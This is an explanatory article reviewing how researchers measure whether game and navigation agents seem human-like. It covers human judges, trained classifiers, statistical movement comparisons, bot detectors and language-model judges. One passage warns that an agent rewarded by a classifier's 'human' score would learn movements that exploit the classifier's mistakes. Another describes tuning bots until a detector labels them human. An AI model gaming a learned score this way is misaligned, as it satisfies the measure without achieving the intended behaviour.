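A good automated measure would save a lot of time and money, because every new version of an agent needs a new round of judging. Basic pay for the 92 people who judged the reward-shaping agent came to about $600. Devlin and colleagues could train one of their automated classifiers in about ten minutes.

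### Is skill a good enough guide?

Task performance is the easiest thing to measure, but Milani and colleagues conclude that standard measures of it are not enough to assess human-likeness. All three agents in the 2023 study reached the goal in about 60 steps, yet judges could usually tell two of them from a human player and not the third. Skill may still affect the judgment, but equally skilled agents can look very different to people.

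An agent can also succeed in a way no person would. Guo and colleagues trained simulated robot hands. One opened a door in 96% of its attempts by pressing the handle with the back of the hand while pulling, and one judge complained that it "opened the door rudely."

More detailed statistics about a run don't solve the problem. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (Colbert and Saeedi, 2022) compared two people and two agents collecting tokens in the same 40 mazes. The people hit 0.75 and 0.46 walls per section of maze, an agent trained by reinforcement learning hit 0.81, and a scripted agent hit 0.16. Anyone who assumed that people hit fewer walls than agents would have mistaken the scripted agent for a person.

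Skill and human-likeness are harder to separate when agents often fail. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) includes 3,049 comparisons of videos from the building game Minecraft. Judges said which player did the task better and, separately, which seemed more human-like. In one task, the player had to make a waterfall and take a picture of it. The best competition entry, GoUp, made a waterfall nearly as often as people did but did much worse than them on the other questions, including human-likeness.

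The paper doesn't report the correlation between rated human-likeness and success, though someone could calculate it from the public data. It might be misleadingly high, because the same judge answered both questions about the same two videos. One judge wrote that a player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot", which is a comment on skill as much as style. The paper recommends automated evaluation for quick feedback during development, but requires human judges for the final result.

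Milani and colleagues suggest that designers of navigation agents adjust traits such as smoothness and then check them with an automated Turing test. They don't report an automated score for their own reward-shaping agent, so their paper doesn't show whether such a test would have agreed with their judges, and the evidence has to come from other agents.

### Classifiers trained to spot the agent

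They have in mind the Automated Navigation Turing Test (ANTT), which Devlin and colleagues introduced in 2021. It consists of six alternative neural networks that each classify a run as human or agent. Their training data was 100 runs by four people and 198 by agents. The labels recorded whether a person or an agent had produced each run, not how human it looked, because human ratings are expensive and the researchers wanted to keep theirs for testing.

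The test used the pairs of videos that the 2021 judges had watched. These videos came from three other people and from different saved versions of the agents. For each pair, a classifier picked the video it rated as more human. The table shows how often it picked the real person and, when both videos showed agents, how often it picked the same agent as most judges.

| What the classifier receives | Picked the real person | Agreed with judges on hybrid against symbolic |
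|---|---|---|
| Character's position, one step at a time | 0.850 | 0.475 |
| Character's position, in short sequences | 0.850 | 0.400 |
| Video frames, one at a time | 0.633 | 0.225 |
| Video frames, in sequences | 0.767 | 0.425 |
| Drawing of the whole path from above | 0.583 | 0.525 |
| Image made by squeezing each frame into a line | 0.717 | 0.475 |

These accuracies come from only 12 pairs of videos, each with one of a person and one of an agent. The researchers trained each classifier five times, so an accuracy of 0.850 means 51 correct picks out of 60. The weakest classifier got 35 out of 60, hardly better than guessing.

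Devlin and colleagues also report high agreement between the best classifiers and the judges on these pairs, but this adds nothing to the accuracy figures. In each of the 12 pairs, most judges picked the real person, so a classifier agreed with the majority exactly when it was right. The result can't show whether a classifier would agree with the judges when they are wrong, as it would have to if an agent fooled them.

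The researchers also gave the classifiers a harder test, which was to predict which pairs judges found easy. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The best classifier scored 0.36 on pairs that included a person, and two scored just below zero. On pairs of agents, all six averaged below zero, and none picked the judges' favourite much more often than chance. Devlin and colleagues accept that predicting these finer judgments remains unsolved.

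Oddly, the best classifiers used only the character's position, without the camera movement that judges often mention. Classifiers that received video were less accurate. The researchers think the video classifiers overfitted, meaning that they learned peculiarities of the training videos that didn't carry over to new ones. Even so, a classifier can evidently identify an agent without the cues people use.

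Devlin and colleagues advise against using these classifiers as a reward for training agents. A fixed classifier makes mistakes, and an agent rewarded for a high "human" score will tend to learn the movements that trigger them. For example, if a classifier had learned to treat slight drifting as human because the four people in its training data drifted, an agent might learn to weave across the map, which would raise its score but look stranger to judges. A classifier is safer as an occasional check on agents trained another way, although a team that keeps only the high-scoring versions still selects for the classifier's mistakes, though more slowly.

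### Comparing movements instead of classifying them

Colbert and Saeedi, who worked at the chip maker AMD, tried a statistical test that needs no trained classifier. It treats an agent's way of moving as a large collection of short movements and asks how far that collection differs from a person's. The test has five steps:

1. Record the character's position throughout each run and cut the path into overlapping pieces of equal length, such as 16 time steps. Shift every piece so that it starts from the same point, which removes the effect of where on the map it happened.
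2. Draw 250 pieces at random from the human runs and 250 from the agent's, and calculate the distance between the two sets.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and find the value that a chosen share of the distances fall below. This share is called alpha, and with an alpha of 0.10 it is 10%.
4. Mix all the human and agent pieces together, draw two sets from the mixture, and calculate their distance. Repeat this 1,000 times too.
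5. Report the share of distances from the mixture that exceed the value found in step 3. This is the p-value.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are human movements, $y$ and $y'$ are the agent's, and $k$ is a number that increases with the similarity of two movements. The formula compares the similarity of movements within each group with the similarity across the groups. If the people and the agent move in the same way, the three terms cancel and the distance is zero.

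Researchers usually use a p-value to decide whether a difference is real, but Colbert and Saeedi use theirs to measure similarity. If the two collections are the same, mixing them changes nothing, so about 90% of the mixed distances exceed the 10% mark and the p-value is about 90%. The more the agent differs from people, the closer the p-value gets to zero.

They applied the test to the 2021 recordings. With 16-step movements and an alpha of 0.10, people compared with people scored 90.4%, the hybrid agent 20.6% and the symbolic agent 8.7%. The ranking stayed the same for every movement length and alpha they tried. They conclude that the test agrees with human judgment, because the 2021 judges preferred the hybrid agent when shown the two agents side by side.

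That is weak evidence that the test agrees with the judges. With only two agents, a random guess would rank them correctly half the time. The human runs also appear to be the 100 that Devlin and colleagues used for training, so the test probably never measured the clips that the judges saw. The 90.4% comes from comparing random halves of runs pooled from the same people. It is the score the test should give to identical collections, and is little guide to how similar two different people's runs are.

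The maze study did compare two individuals, and the learning agent scored higher than they did in seven of the 12 settings. With four-step movements and an alpha of 0.10, for example, the two people scored 70.1% against each other, while the agent scored 74.2% against both people's runs combined. The scripted agent scored zero in every setting. The learning agent can score higher than the people without being more human than they are. If one person tends to turn sharply and the other gently, an agent that turns moderately may be closer to the two combined than they are to each other. A high score therefore doesn't prove that people would mistake the agent for a human.

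The size of the p-value also means little by itself. When Colbert and Saeedi raised alpha to 0.50, the hybrid agent's score fell from 20.6% to 1.7%, although its movement hadn't changed. Drawing more pieces at a time should also lower an agent's score, because larger samples make a given difference easier to detect. They drew 1,000 at a time in the maze study and 250 in the other, so scores from the two studies can't be compared directly.

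The pieces are probably too short to capture much of what judges describe. The longest human run had about 1,900 time steps, which suggests that the game recorded a position roughly 60 times a second. Each 16-step piece would then last about a quarter of a second, which is long enough to show a sudden turn but not whether a character is lost or has ignored an obvious path.

### People's judgments may not fit one scale

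Devlin and colleagues also had the 2021 judges compare the hybrid and symbolic agents directly. The judges chose the hybrid agent as more human-like in 78% of these comparisons in one study and 62% in the other. But they also found it easier to tell the hybrid agent from a real person, with a mean accuracy of 84%, compared with 77% for the symbolic agent.

No single score can match both results. Suppose a person, the hybrid agent and the symbolic agent have human-likeness scores $s_P$, $s_H$ and $s_S$, and judges are more likely to choose one video over another the further its score is ahead. The direct comparison requires $s_H>s_S$. It follows that

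$$s_P-s_H<s_P-s_S$$

so the person is less far ahead of the hybrid agent, and judges should pick the person *less* often against it. They picked the person more often. Colbert and Saeedi's test puts the hybrid agent closer to people, so it matches the direct comparison and contradicts the other one.

The conflict may have been partly luck, since the difference in accuracy was barely significant and both agents had the same median in the 2023 repeat. The evidence that judgments depend on context is firmer. The gap between 0.78 and 0.62 was statistically significant (p = 0.013), though both groups were comparing the same two agents. Devlin and colleagues had matched the characteristics of the clips, and suggest that what the judges had already watched may have influenced them. Judges in the study with the higher figure also compared the hybrid agent with people, while the others compared the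 symbolic agent with people. A measure that uses only the two videos being compared can't reproduce such an effect.

### Detecting a machine is a different task

A program that predicts what people will perceive should give the answers they would give, including their mistakes, whereas a program that detects machines should correctly identify who produced the run. The two are easy to confuse when judges are nearly always right, as they were in 2021.

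Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, built a neural network detector for *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a turn-based game in which two players command small squads. Its inputs are maps of the last 250 states of a match and figures such as the damage each side has dealt. It achieved an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for an earlier system that used 20 summary figures per match.

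For human players, the F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of human players the network labels as human, $FP$ is the number of bots it labels as human, and $FN$ is the number of human players it labels as bots. The published 0.92 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for bots. The averaging matters because people took part in fewer than 4% of the 93,195 matches, so a program that always answered "bot" would nearly always be right and yet have an average F1 of only about 0.5.

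The network did worse on people than its average score suggests. When it labelled a player as human, it was right 87% of the time, and it identified 81% of the human players. Together these give an F1 score of about 0.84 for people, so given the average, its score for bots must have been nearly perfect.

No human judge rated anything in this experiment, so a high score doesn't mean that the bots looked artificial. The network could use statistics that a spectator would never calculate, such as the share of total damage that was done to a player's own side. This is what a company needs to catch people who cheat with bots, but it is less useful for deciding whether a character will look natural.

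Świechowski and Ślęzak nevertheless propose using such a network to check the quality of bots. Developers would improve their bots until the network classified them as human, then retrain it and repeat the process. Retraining would make it harder for bots to exploit a fixed set of the network's mistakes. But the network could still classify bots by any difference from people, so developers might spend months removing differences that no player could see.

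The reward-shaping agent would be a good test of whether an ANTT classifier can predict the judges' choices or only detect agents, because judges typically did no better than chance at telling this agent from a real person. A classifier that still picked the real person 85% of the time would be excellent at detecting the agent but a poor substitute for the judges. If its accuracy fell to 50%, it might be predicting their judgments, though it would also have to choose the same video as they did in each pair. Devlin and colleagues have released the classifier code, so researchers with recordings of the agent could try this.

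### Do newer measures agree with people?

Guo and colleagues reported a computed similarity score and human judgments for seven agents that control a simulated hand. Their main measure, dynamic time warping, lines up an agent's run with a person's by stretching or compressing time, then adds up the differences that remain. They rescaled it so that a score of 1 means the agent is as close to people as people are to each other, and 0 means it is no closer than an agent acting at random. Nineteen judges then compared each agent with a person on four tasks.

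The table shows the average similarity of the states each agent passed through and how often judges mistook the agent for the person. IQL, SAC and RLPD are three standard learning algorithms. "Human sequences" marks the versions built on recorded human actions.

| Agent | Similarity to people | Judges fooled |
|---|---|---|
| IQL with human sequences | 0.63 | 32% |
| SAC with human sequences | 0.56 | 34% |
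| RLPD with human sequences | 0.56 | 39% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 13% |
| Direct imitation of people | 0.16 | 24% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 24% |
| SAC | −0.49 | 19% |

Human sequences improve both an agent's similarity score and its success at fooling judges. Across all seven agents, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.65. But this correlation comes entirely from the gap between the top three agents and the other four, and within each group it is negative. Of the bottom four, plain IQL scored as the most similar to people but fooled the fewest judges. A developer could use this score to confirm a large improvement, but not to choose between two agents of the same kind.

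Plain IQL and SAC also repeat the conflict from 2021. When each agent was paired with a person, judges mistook SAC for the human slightly more often than IQL, in about 14 of 76 choices compared with ten. That difference is small enough that it too could be chance. When judges mostly compared agents with each other, IQL won 38% of its comparisons and SAC only 14%, and the similarity score matches this result.

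Luqman and colleagues found something similar with ten agents and 22 judges. Their IQL agent had the highest average similarity, 0.67, and fooled judges 38% of the time. Their RLPD agent scored 0.62 but fooled them 43% of the time. This comparison is imperfect because the similarity scores reflect an agent's usual behavior, while the judges saw only clips from its best runs. For each agent and task, the researchers ranked 25 runs by a combination of success and human-likeness and drew the clips from the top five.

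Another option is to use a language model as the judge. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on characters in a simulated family, using 32 criteria such as whether a character keeps its promises. The model matched the human verdicts 33% of the time when it read a log of events, 40% when it could search the log, and 70% when it controlled a family member and could talk to the other characters.

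The improvement came mainly from better evidence. The two models that worked from logs reached a verdict in little more than half of cases, often because nothing relevant had happened. For example, a log can't show how a character handles an insult if nobody insults it. The model inside the simulation could create the relevant situation, and it reached a verdict 92% of the time.

These criteria concern social behaviour, so a studio can't use the 70% to predict how well a model would judge walking and running. A navigation clip always contains some navigation, but it won't show how a character reacts when somebody steps into its path. An automated judge that only watches recordings would miss this, as the HNTT's human judges did.
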